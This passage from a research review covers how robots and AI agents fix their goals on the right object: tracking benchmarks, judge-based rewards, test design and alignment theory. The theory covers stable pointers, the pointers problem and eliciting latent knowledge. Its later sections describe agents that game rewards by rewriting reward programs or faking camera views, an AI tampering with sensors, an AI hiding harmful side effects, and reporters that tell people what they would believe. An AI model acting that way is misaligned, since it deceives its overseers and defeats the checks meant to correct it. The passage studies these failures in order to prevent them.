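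DobotTrack's memory shares a weakness with video trackers that store their own masks. If an earlier box was on the wrong person, the memory keeps that person's details. Deng and colleagues shifted and resized the boxes during training, which prepares the model for imprecise boxes but not for boxes on the wrong person. They leave that problem to future work. One possible remedy is distractor-aware memory, which stores a view of the target beside a lookalike.

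The table gives the main results, with collision rates in brackets. Another system, LightNav-0, has the highest distracted-tracking score that Deng and colleagues list (82.6%).

| System | Single target (%) | Distracted (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackVLA | 85.1 (1.7) | 57.6 (5.8) | 50.2 (17.1) |
| ReferTrack | 89.4 (1.6) | 73.3 (7.6) | 74.1 (7.7) |
| VLX-Go | – | 58.2 (10.1) | 60.9 (10.4) |
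| DobotTrack | 90.2 (3.6) | 72.5 (8.3) | 70.9 (6.6) |

Small differences in this table mean little. Lee and colleagues found that the public evaluation program set the target's identity only in the first episode of each run, so later episodes could score the robot on the wrong person. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also found in *TRACE* that information leaked between episodes, and correcting this changed some scores by several points. Even with a corrected program, about 23% of episodes had a different outcome when Lee and colleagues evaluated the same model again. ReferTrack and DobotTrack's lead of about 15 points over TrackVLA in distracted tracking is probably too large to be an artefact, but VLX-Go's lead of 0.6 points could be one.

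### Results on real robots

None of the four papers measured how often a physical robot followed the right person among lookalikes. Wang and colleagues compared TrackVLA on a four-legged robot with a commercial camera drone, the DJI Flip, in ten runs per condition. Both succeeded in every run in the open. TrackVLA succeeded in nine runs when obstacles hid the target and seven when the target moved fast, compared with seven and five for the drone. Each difference is only two runs, and these conditions test occlusion and speed, not whether the system can tell lookalikes apart.

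The evidence for ReferTrack and DobotTrack consists of example runs. A humanoid robot with ReferTrack followed the right person while others walked nearby, and a four-legged robot with DobotTrack did the same on an outdoor path. Lee and colleagues write that, in their own deployments, models with higher distracted-tracking scores were better to use around other people, but they did not run a controlled study. The gains in identification found in simulation may well carry over to robots, but nobody has shown to what extent.

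### Rewarding the right object

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things out, and training makes the behaviour that earns a high reward more common. A simulator keeps an ID for every object, so it can reward the agent only when the referent itself reaches the person's hand. This reward is the *de re* utility function, which is very hard to compute outside a simulator.

Such a reward helps the binding only if training can change the part of the model that chooses the object. Lyu and colleagues rewarded a person-following robot for staying with the true target and penalised it for collisions. They trained only the part that plans the path and froze everything that recognises people. As they point out, this training can't change which person the robot treats as the target, only how long it keeps following that person. In distracted tracking, success rose from 41.4% to 44.0%, but collisions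 also rose, from 11.0% to 13.8%. Doubling the collision penalty increased collisions further.

Adding a safety check that slows the robot at risky moments reduced collisions to 9.8%. But the check used the simulator's own information about which person was the target. When the check used an ordinary person detector instead, the benefit shrank from about four points to one.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

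Outside a simulator, developers often use a learned judge, a model that scores a robot's camera images against the instruction. The judge can confuse the same objects that the robot confuses. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced one such judge, reports that another judge, RoboReward, often gave full marks when the robot handled an object other than the target bowl. In one recording in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot dropped a product into the wrong basket, and two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both counted it as progress.

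Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm on such scores. The arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the upper drawer was the distractor. Training with Robometer as the judge raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training with the simulator's true result raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures about the same.

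The usual checks on a judge would have missed this. The success rate was rising, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. It did so only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, which are easy to recognise.

A formula explains why both outcomes grow. Suppose training raises the average score while keeping the robot's behaviour close to what it was. If *p*<sub>0</sub>(*c*) is the original share of outcome *c* and *r<sub>c</sub>* is its average score, the new share is roughly

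$$p(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

where a smaller β allows larger changes. An outcome becomes more common, at least at first, if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. The table applies the formula to the drawer task with β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Before (%) | Average score | Formula (%) | Measured after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17 | 0.64 | 30 | 27 |
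| Wrong drawer | 14 | 0.61 | 23 | 25 |
| Neither | 69 | 0.18 | 47 | 48 |

The judge scores the right drawer slightly above the wrong one, but it scores both far above doing nothing useful, so training turns useless attempts into a mix of right-drawer and wrong-drawer attempts. The effect also appeared on a real arm, where the share of wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with the judge, compared with 10.0% after training with the true result.

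This suggests a check that the developer can do before training, which is to run the untrained robot a few hundred times, label the wrong-object failures, and compare the failures' average score with that of the attempts they could replace. The check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, including seven in which they made the prediction in advance. In a stacking task, it flagged one of three layouts. Training raised the share of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout and eliminated them in the other two.

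They also found a repair, in which the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started after each attempt, then redraws the images and sends those to the judge. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then seems to have done nothing. With this change, Robometer worked about as well as the true result. But the repair needs a simulator that knows which object is which, so it doesn't help a robot that learns from real attempts. For such a robot, people can label the outcomes, or the developer can give the judge evidence that the robot lacks, such as a sensor on each drawer or a tag under each cup.

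The four combinations of cups and requests are also a good test for a judge. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one.

### Explicit and implicit bindings

ReferTrack has an explicit binding, because at every step it chooses a box number that shows whom it is following. TrackVLA's binding is implicit, because it plans a path without first indicating which person to follow. DobotTrack is in between, because it draws a box around the target, which its path planner can use but doesn't have to.

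Implicit bindings avoid some failures of explicit ones. ReferTrack can't choose a person the detector missed, and in a large crowd it considers only the biggest boxes, so it may leave out a distant target. Wang and colleagues argue that errors accumulate when recognition and planning are separate, and that training them together lets each support the other. High scores may not require an explicit choice, since DobotTrack does nearly as well as ReferTrack with a fifth of the parameters and no separate detector.

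The main advantage of an explicit binding is that people and other programs can use it. A developer can train the choice directly, measure how often it is wrong, and replace it with the correct one to see how much of the failure comes from wrong choices, as in ReferTrack's comparison. While the robot is working, a second program can compare the chosen box with stored photographs, and a user can correct it. An explicit binding can also record that the target is absent, which ReferTrack learns to do from questions that describe someone who isn't in the picture.

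These benefits depend on the robot acting on what it has identified, which MolmoAct and π0.5 often failed to do. A model that writes out an object's path may also fail to follow it when a separate part of the model controls the arm. A developer who adds an explicit binding should therefore include training examples in which changing only the binding, for instance from the blue cup to the green one, changes the correct movement.

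When a mistake would do serious harm, an explicit binding is worth using even if it lowers the success rate by a few points. For a program that deletes files or volumes, it has almost no downside, because the system already supplies an ID that the agent can store and a test environment can check.

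## Testing whether the agent holds on to the right object

A robot that fetches the right cup in an ordinary run may be following the cup, or it may be repeating a movement that works on a familiar table. To find out which, a tester repeats the run, changing one thing each time. If two things change at once, the tester can't tell which caused a failure.

### One change at a time

In the table, the person points at a blue cup and wants that very cup. A green cup nearby is the distractor.

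| Change | What a correctly bound robot does | Wrong outcomes and likely faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Fetches the blue cup. | Takes the green cup: wrong resolution. Drops the blue cup: skill error. |
| 2. Move the blue cup to an empty spot | Goes to the new spot. | Grasps at the old spot: it learnt a place. |
| 3. Exchange the two cups | Goes to the blue cup in its new place. | Takes the green cup: it learnt a place. |
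| 4. Remove the blue cup | Reports that the cup is missing. | Takes the green cup: silent substitution. Grasps at nothing: it never checks that the cup is there. |
| 5. Add an identical blue cup while the robot watches | Stays with the original. | Takes the copy: identity switch, or it stored only the design. |
| 6. Hide the blue cup, then reveal it | Recognises it, or asks. | Takes the green cup: failed re-identification. Reports the blue cup missing: it lost the record, or its matching is too strict. |
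| 7. Turn, fill or stain the blue cup | Fetches it. | Reports it missing: it relies on features that change. |
| 8. Ask for the green cup in the original scene | Goes to the green cup. | Takes the blue cup: scene shortcut. Goes to the green cup's usual place: instruction shortcut. |

Step 8 is needed because the exchange in step 3 can't distinguish the two shortcuts, as Zhang and colleagues found. It works only if the green cup is away from its usual place, since otherwise a robot with the instruction shortcut would find it by luck. In step 5, taking the copy is a fault only on the individual reading. If the tester hides two identical, unmarked cups and shuffles them out of sight, no robot can tell them apart afterwards, so the correct response is to ask.

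A useful variation on step 4 is to remove the object the robot usually fetches and ask for a different one. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, three VLAs touched the requested object in 39.0% of attempts with the usual object present and 64.4% without it. Many of the failures therefore happened because the usual object distracted the models from one they were able to reach.

The timing of a change determines what it tests. If the tester moves the cup before the person points, the run tests whether the robot's movements depend on the cup's position. Moving the cup after the person points tests tracking if the robot can see the move, and re-identification if it can't. The tester should also move the cup after the arm has started to reach, because many robots plan a short series of movements and carry them out without looking again. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) includes a simulated task of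 this type, in which the robot has to grasp a toy that changes speed and direction every two seconds.

For step 5, the tester needs to know which copy is the original. *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining* (2026) uses three identical red cubes that a second arm shuffles. The robot has to lift the cube that started in the middle, and the simulator checks the cube's internal ID. On a real table, the tester can identify the original by a mark under its base, provided the robot can't see the mark.

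All eight steps work for a program that edits files. The tester can move the file to another folder, swap two files' names, delete one, copy it, restart the program halfway through, change the file's contents, or ask for its neighbour. The file system's log then shows which file the program changed first.

### Recording the first object touched

Task success depends on both the binding and everything else the robot has to do. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, describes ten trials in which a system chose the correct weight every time but completed the task only eight times, because the weight slipped or fell. From the 80% success rate alone, a reader could not tell that the binding never failed. A robot can also succeed without any binding to the object. If it always reaches to the left, it succeeds whenever the cup is on the left.

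The tester should therefore record which object the robot touched first, where the gripper first closed, and whether the robot finished the task. Recording contact at any point in the run is too loose a measure, because the robot may touch both objects. In one set of tasks in *When Vision Overrides Language*, the model π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of attempts and the scene's usual object in 37.1%, so it touched both in at least 8%. In a crowded scene, the robot may have to push something aside to reach the cup, so where the gripper first closed is a better guide than which object the robot touched first.

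Some success rules also let a robot find the right object by trial and error. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as successful if the goal condition holds at any moment, which is reasonable for many tasks but too lenient for a pointed goal. *FM-VLA* (2026) uses a stricter rule when a block is hidden under one of two cups. The robot may lift each cup only once, so it can't keep reopening cups until it finds the block. To test memory alone, the tester should go further and score the first cup lifted.

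Recording the arm's whole path also helps. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found cases in which VLAs had similar success rates under the same change but moved very differently in their successful runs. A robot that starts towards the green cup and corrects itself at the last moment passes the test, but its path is a sign that it may fail in other runs.

People or sensors should fill in these records for now. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, four vision-language models watched videos of robot runs and sorted each into one of five outcomes. None was right more than about 63% of the time for any robot model. Gemini 3.1 reported an attempted grasp in more than half of the runs where the gripper had touched nothing.

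### MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA

A tracker gives an answer in every frame, so researchers score it over a whole video. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) compares the main measures for trackers that follow several objects at once. Each tracker draws boxes and gives each box a label, such as "cup 1". A box that overlaps a real object closely enough is a true positive (TP). An object with no box is a false negative (FN), and a box with no object is a false positive (FP).

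MOTA, or multi-object tracking accuracy, adds up the errors and divides by the number of boxes that a perfect tracker would draw:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDSW}{\text{true boxes}}$$

*IDSW* is the number of identity switches, meaning the moments when an object's label differs from its previous one.

IDF1 pairs each label with one real object for the whole video, using the pairing that gives the highest score. Boxes that agree with the pairing are identity true positives (*IDTP*). The remaining true boxes are *IDFN*, and the remaining boxes from the tracker are *IDFP*:

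$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{IDTP}{IDTP + \tfrac{1}{2}IDFN + \tfrac{1}{2}IDFP}$$

HOTA, or higher order tracking accuracy, combines a score for detection with a score for identity:

$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA} \times \text{AssA}}, \qquad \text{DetA} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN + FP}$$

AssA is the average score over all correct boxes. Each box scores *TPA*/(*TPA* + *FNA* + *FPA*), where *TPA* is the number of frames in which the box's object has the same label as in that box, *FNA* is the number in which the object has another label or none, and *FPA* is the number in which the label is on something else. The final HOTA score is an average over 19 settings for how closely a box must overlap its object.

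Suppose a tracker detects two cups perfectly for 100 frames but swaps their labels after frame 60. The only errors are two identity switches, one for each cup, among 200 true boxes, so MOTA is 1 − 2/200 = 0.99.

For IDF1, the best pairing matches the first 60 frames, which gives 120 correct boxes and 80 errors of each type. Each error counts as half, so the score is 120/(120 + 40 + 40) = 0.60.

DetA is 1. For association, each box in the first 60 frames scores 60/(60 + 40 + 40) = 0.43, and each box in the last 40 scores 40/(40 + 60 + 60) = 0.25. The average over all boxes is 0.36, and HOTA is its square root, 0.60.

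MOTA barely changes because it counts a swap once, however long the tracker stays on the wrong cup. Among the ten best trackers on one benchmark in 2020, missed and extra boxes affected MOTA about 99 times as much as identity switches did. MOTA can also miss a swap. Luiten and colleagues give the example of one object that appears only in the first frame and another that appears only in the second. A tracker that treats them as a single object gets a perfect score of 1.0. A robot would make the same mistake if someone replaced the cup with another.

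A pointed goal concerns only one object, so a measure for single-object tracking suits it better. *HQ-SMem* (2025) lists the measures used in the VOTS tracking competition. Besides robustness, they include drift-rate error (the share of frames in which the tracker has drifted off the target), not-reported error (the share in which it wrongly reports the target absent) and absence-detection quality (the share in which it correctly reports an absence). Separate measures are useful because a false report of absence is safer than drift. *Drift-Resilient Temporal Priors for Visual Tracking* (2026) reports a method that cut drift-rate error from 10% to 8% on DiDi, a set of videos with many distractors.

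All these measures weight every frame equally, but a robot acts at one moment. Suppose it grasps at frame 100 in three runs, and two cups are detected perfectly in each.

| Run | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Cup the robot grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged after frame 60 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Wrong |
| Labels exchanged after frame 20 and restored after frame 60 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Right |
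| Labels exchanged after frame 95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | Wrong |

The third run has the best scores but ends with the wrong cup. The second has the lowest MOTA, because MOTA penalises the correction as another switch, yet it is the only run that ends with the right cup. Luiten and colleagues also describe an online version of HOTA that ignores later frames, but it also averages over the video. For an irreversible act such as deleting a volume, the tester should report separately how often the binding was on the referent when the agent acted.

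### Controls

A control shows whether a robot could pass the test without a binding. The simplest control is to omit the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.4% of LIBERO's Object tasks with the instruction and 98.2% without it, so its ordinary score on those tasks can't show whether it understood the request. On the Goal tasks, which share one scene, its success fell from 97.9% to 10.0% without the instruction. A nonsense instruction is a useful second control because a robot may treat an empty instruction as a special case.

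To test memory, the tester also runs a model that sees only the current image. If this model does better than chance, something in the scene reveals the answer, such as the transparent cups that Liu and Lee removed from real cup games. Cherepanov and colleagues trained π0.5 without memory on tasks in which the deciding cue disappears. On the seven tasks with a fixed number of equally likely choices, it succeeded 33 times in 140, while a model that guessed but moved perfectly would have succeeded about 35 times. They found no clear sign that the scenes revealed the answer.

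Their benchmark also has ten tasks in which the cue stays visible. If a robot fails those too, its memory is probably not the main problem.

Comparing a system with one that guesses can also show how much of a low score comes from poor grasping. In one task in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, two mugs drop onto a surface and one of them covers a ball. A system that remembered where the ball was lifted the right mug in 28.2% of runs. The same grasping software lifted the right mug in 17.3% of runs when it chose at random. A random choice between two mugs is right half the time, so the software probably lifted the mug it chose in only about 35% of runs. If the grasping was equally good in both versions, the first system chose the right mug in about 80% of runs.

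The same reasoning applies to the 75.0% that *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports for a shell game on a real robot. Random guessing would score 50% with two cups and 33% with three, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing the number of cups.

Finally, the position of each cup, the robot's starting position and the order of the tests should be random. If people choose the positions, they may put the blue cup on the left more often without noticing. With few runs, it is safer to balance the positions exactly, as *FM-VLA* does with nine runs for each cup.

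### How many runs

A robot that makes no errors in a test may still have a substantial error rate. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no errors in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is 1.0%. With no errors in 50 runs, the number per task in *LIBERO-PRO*, it is 5.8%, and with none in 18, the number per task in *FM-VLA*, it is 15%. A single error in 300 runs raises the bound to 1.6%. If a tester calculates this bound for each of eight changes, there is up to a one-in-three chance that at least one true error rate is above its bound.

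The bound holds only for the conditions that the tester sampled, so it doesn't extend to another kitchen. Repeated runs on the same table also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, three differently built models all succeeded in 38 of 1,000 scenes, although only 5.5 would be expected if their successes were unrelated. Some scenes were evidently easier than others for every model. Suppose a tester makes 30 runs in each of ten scenes and sees no errors. If the scene alone decides the outcome, those 300 runs amount to only ten observations, and the robot could fail in up to 26% of scenes.

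### What the benchmarks vary

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built one of the largest robustness tests for VLAs, with 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. They varied the object layout, camera viewpoint, arm's starting position, wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks. In their first tests, its success rate fell to 59.7% with a new viewpoint and 37.2% with a new starting position, but only to 92.4% with a new background.

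Separating the two kinds of layout change gives the most informative result about the binding. Adding unfamiliar objects hardly affected five of the ten models, but moving the target sharply reduced success. A tester who had only added unfamiliar objects might have concluded that these models were following the target.

Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, with one run per variant, which is enough to estimate the average precisely but not to judge any single variant.

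A high score on LIBERO-Plus is still weak evidence that a robot's goal is linked to the right object. The reworded instructions keep the same goal, so a robot can ignore them without lowering its score. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in a separate experiment, success fell almost to zero. They also never altered the target object itself.

| Study | What the tests vary | Time for which the target or cue is out of sight |
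|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | Layout, camera, starting position, wording, lighting, background, noise | None |
| *LIBERO-PRO* | Objects' colour, texture and size, their places, wording, task, surroundings | None |
| *When Vision Overrides Language* | The request, in familiar scenes | None |
| *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* | Clutter, covers, containers, camera and robot positions | Less than two minutes |
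| Cherepanov and colleagues | What the robot has to remember, and for how long | Less than four minutes |

Long gaps are the clearest omission. Cherepanov and colleagues could calculate the gap between the cue's disappearance and the action for 70 of their 90 tasks. In 28 of these, it was longer than 16 observations, the longest history used by any fixed-window VLA in their survey. At ten observations a second, 16 observations span only 1.6 seconds. When someone asks for their cup after lunch, the gap is an hour. *RoboMemArena* (2026) adds identical containers and a shell game on a real robot, but these too test memory only within a single task.

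These benchmarks also never change how an individual object looks between two sightings, as when a cup comes back from the dishwasher without its stain. *LIBERO-PRO* gives objects a different look from the one in training, but this tests whether the robot recognises the kind of object, not the individual.

These tests also don't include an attacker, and random variation can't replace one. The tester should ask someone to try to make the robot take the wrong cup, and repeat the exercise after every fix.

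### An acceptance report for the cup-fetching robot

All the figures in this example are invented.

The robot must fetch the exact cup that a person points at, in one kitchen with up to 12 similar cups. Before testing, the developer requires the 95% upper bound on the rate of touching a wrong cup first to be below 2% for each change. Each of the eight changes gets 300 runs, with a new random arrangement every run. At two minutes a run, the 2,400 runs take 80 hours.

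"Correct" means the robot touched the right cup first or, when the cup was absent, touched nothing and reported it missing. "Other" covers false reports of a missing cup and runs in which the robot did nothing. Dropped cups are recorded separately as skill errors.

| Change | Correct | Wrong cup first | Other | Upper bound for wrong cup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Cup moved | 296 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
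| Cup exchanged with distractor | 297 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Cup removed while the robot is away | 279 | 18 | 3 | 8.8 |
| Identical cup added in view | 295 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Cup hidden for ten minutes | 281 | 4 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Cup turned, filled or stained | 283 | 1 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Distractor requested | 298 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

With no gesture and no words, the robot touched no cup in 97 of 100 control runs. In 300 runs with two cups, a version without any record of the pointing chose the right cup 148 times, or 49%, so the scenes contained no clues to which cup was right.

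The robot fails on removed and hidden cups. In most of the 18 errors with a removed cup, it accepted a lookalike that matched the stored photographs poorly. The developer decides to require a closer match, which will probably make the robot falsely report more often that the cup is missing. The developer then has to repeat all eight tests with new arrangements, because the stricter rule could also affect cups that have been turned or stained.

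Until the robot passes, the developer lets it fetch a cup without asking only when the cup has stayed in view since the person pointed at it. If the robot has lost sight of the cup at any point, it must show the person a photograph of the cup it has found and wait for an answer. The approval doesn't cover other kitchens, more than 12 similar cups or anyone who is trying to deceive the robot.

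## Pointing at things in the world as an alignment problem

An agent with perfect perception would avoid most of the failures described so far, such as losing the cup behind an arm or mistaking an identical cup for the original. Alignment theorists argue that it could still end up with the wrong goal. Developers can specify the goal only through rewards, labels and camera images, which are signs that the cup has arrived, and a capable agent may find ways to produce those signs without delivering the cup. The agent would then be faking the signs itself, whereas in the attacks on trackers and robot arms somebody else made the fakes.

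### Goals about rewards, observations and the environment

The alignment researcher Abram Demski compares several designs in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). A standard reinforcement learning agent predicts how much reward each plan will bring and picks the plan with the most. An observation-utility agent instead judges each plan with the utility function it has now. That function may take the agent's observations *o* as its input, or it may take the history of the world *w*. This gives three possible quantities to maximise:

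$$E[R \mid \text{plan}], \qquad E[U(o) \mid \text{plan}], \qquad E[U(w) \mid \text{plan}]$$

Here *R* is the reward and *E* is the expected value. Suppose a robot has to bring a person a cup, and a program gives the robot a reward of 1 when the camera shows the cup in the person's hand. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Plan | Expected reward | Expected utility of observations | Expected utility of the outcome |
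|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cup | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Show the camera a video of the cup arriving | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Rewrite the program that pays the reward | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises reward will rewrite the program that computes its reward. An agent that evaluates plans with its current utility function gains nothing by doing this, because that function assigns no value to a future in which no cup appears on camera. It gains nothing by changing its utility function either, because it evaluates that plan with the current function too. But if the function takes only observations as input, the agent will play a video of a cup to the camera. It will fetch the cup only if its utility function depends on the state of the environment.

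It is difficult to give an agent such a function. Demski imagines training a system to build bridges by showing it examples. If a neural network learns to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images, a video of a bridge will satisfy it. The developers can add negative examples with a television in front of the camera, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the network stays the same.

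In a better design, the agent first learns a model of the world purely by trying to predict well. A classifier then learns which states of that model contain a properly built bridge. Such an agent could reject a new kind of fake for the right reason, because its model would contain no bridge. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes something similar. A designer who knows that the environment contains certain objects writes specifications that will match those objects in the learned model, then defines the utility function in terms of the objects' states.

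Demski points out a serious problem with the classifier. Because people label the training examples, "a situation that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" fits the data at least as well as "bridge-building", and fits better if the labellers made mistakes. With the blue and green cups, a developer could rule out each shortcut by adding examples in which it gave the wrong answer. That doesn't work here, because people would label the new examples too, and the shortcut would match whatever labels they gave.

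Demski suggests asking people about bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. To do this, the system would have to describe what is in its model in terms people understand, which he considers a hard problem in its own right.

### Values that exist only in someone's model

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, describes a further difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables that people infer from what they see and hear but never observe directly. People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates, so someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't merely want the friend to look happy.

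Suppose a person asks a robot to look after a cup. The person believes the cup is clean (*C*), belonged to their grandmother (*G*), and is lucky (*L*). In their causal model, *C* affects how the cup looks, *G* explains the chip in its rim, and *L* causes good days. Their utility is *u*(*C*, *G*, *L*). The robot has a more accurate model with different variables *Y*, such as the number of bacteria on the cup, the past positions of objects, and how well the person slept.

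| Variable in the person's model | Counterpart in the robot's model |
|---|---|
| Clean | A function of the bacteria and residue on the surface |
| Grandmother's | A fact about the cup's past, which may have left no trace |
| Lucky | None |

To apply the person's utility function, the robot needs a translation for each variable:

$$U(Y) = u\bigl(f_C(Y),\, f_G(Y),\, f_L(Y)\bigr)$$

The pointers problem is to say which functions, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model of the world, and what would make a translation correct. Wentworth's own example of a variable without a counterpart is the happiness of ghosts. The robot could arrange for the person to have good days or convince them that the cup is lucky, but the person wanted the cup to actually be lucky.

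Wentworth argues that this leaves the AI with two bad options. It can use the person's model and make poor predictions, or use its own, in which the inputs to the person's utility function may not exist. Building a better AI doesn't remove the difficulty, because the mistaken variables are in the person's model.

Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds. They rank worlds low if mass graves appear in the news, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people prefer killings to stay out of the news. Ranking the AI's plans instead works only if people can predict the effects, and a plan may not fit into their view of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. The AI also can't learn from people's choices how much they value things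 they can't affect, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never meet.

A review posted with Wentworth's essay notes that people's models of the world change as they learn. It suggests, following Demski, that the AI should adopt the user's prior beliefs as well as the user's utility function, so that running the AI is rational from the user's point of view. An AI that starts from the same beliefs would need an advantage such as extra sensors or more computing power to outperform the user.

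### When the agent's own model changes

The same difficulty can arise within a single agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving its goal undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things a model assumes to exist.

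His remedy is a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent can then judge a new state *s* by the old utility function:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U_{\text{old}}(\phi(s))$$

The map can be probabilistic, in which case the agent takes an average. De Blanc chooses the map so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. The best map his program found matched each new end with the old end on the same side, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle location about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

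The same map can be applied to a less obvious goal. If the agent had wanted to stand at the third of the four locations, the fourth of the five would now score 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The map preserves "one step from the right-hand end" rather than "two steps from the left". That is sensible, but it may not be what the designer meant, and we can't determine the intended meaning from the corridor's structure.

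De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical when that number is large. Demski's classifier is another way to handle a change of model, since the agent can relearn it from the original examples each time, but the problem with the labels remains.

### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, one researcher argued that a capable AI will understand English very well, so people could identify the right variable in its model by describing the concept in a sentence. The researcher imagined an alien who discusses happiness with a person until they share the concept, but doesn't care whether people are happy. On this view, the pointing has succeeded and the remaining problem is motivation.

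Wentworth replied that even if the concept exists somewhere in the AI, developers still have to know where it is or have some other way of using it in training. Suppose an AI has learned in training to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still produce a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

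Much of this dispute is about what to call the problem. Both sides accept that an AI can understand a concept without having it as a goal. Robots already show a simple version of this. When a bottle was moved, π0.5's attention followed it, but its arm usually went to the old place. Another commenter doubted that an AI would understand people's concepts so easily, because its concept of a fusion generator might cover only what makes fusion efficient, while the person's includes safety features they never thought to mention.

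### The diamond in the SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI that guards a diamond. The AI runs the SmartVault, a building with so many sensors and mechanisms that people can't operate it themselves. A trained predictor takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

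To predict the video correctly after tampering, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an additional part of the model that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can give correct answers in simple cases, where they understand everything that happened. But two very different reporters would give those same answers.

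- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The two reporters agree whenever people judge correctly, so correct labels can't distinguish them. They disagree when a video fools people, which is when the answer matters most. Labels from people who were fooled favour the simulator, because it predicts their mistakes. Suppose each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%. One such label then favours the simulator by 99 to 1, and two favour it by almost 10,000 to 1. Real training also favours the simulator, though it doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

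More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. They don't want to depend on sensors, though, because a sufficiently capable AI might defeat them all, and because they consider it unstable to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI guarding it. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of cases with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal would reward reporters whose answers depend on what really happened.

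Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized part of this argument as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They represented training as a causal diagram in which the reward can depend only on variables that the developers observe. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those measurements, but nobody measured the sunshine, so the reward can't depend on whether the sun was shining.

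There is a proof that no feedback-based training that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that the evaluation would count as true. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to go wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the inside of the model.

### Whether any known method points at the world

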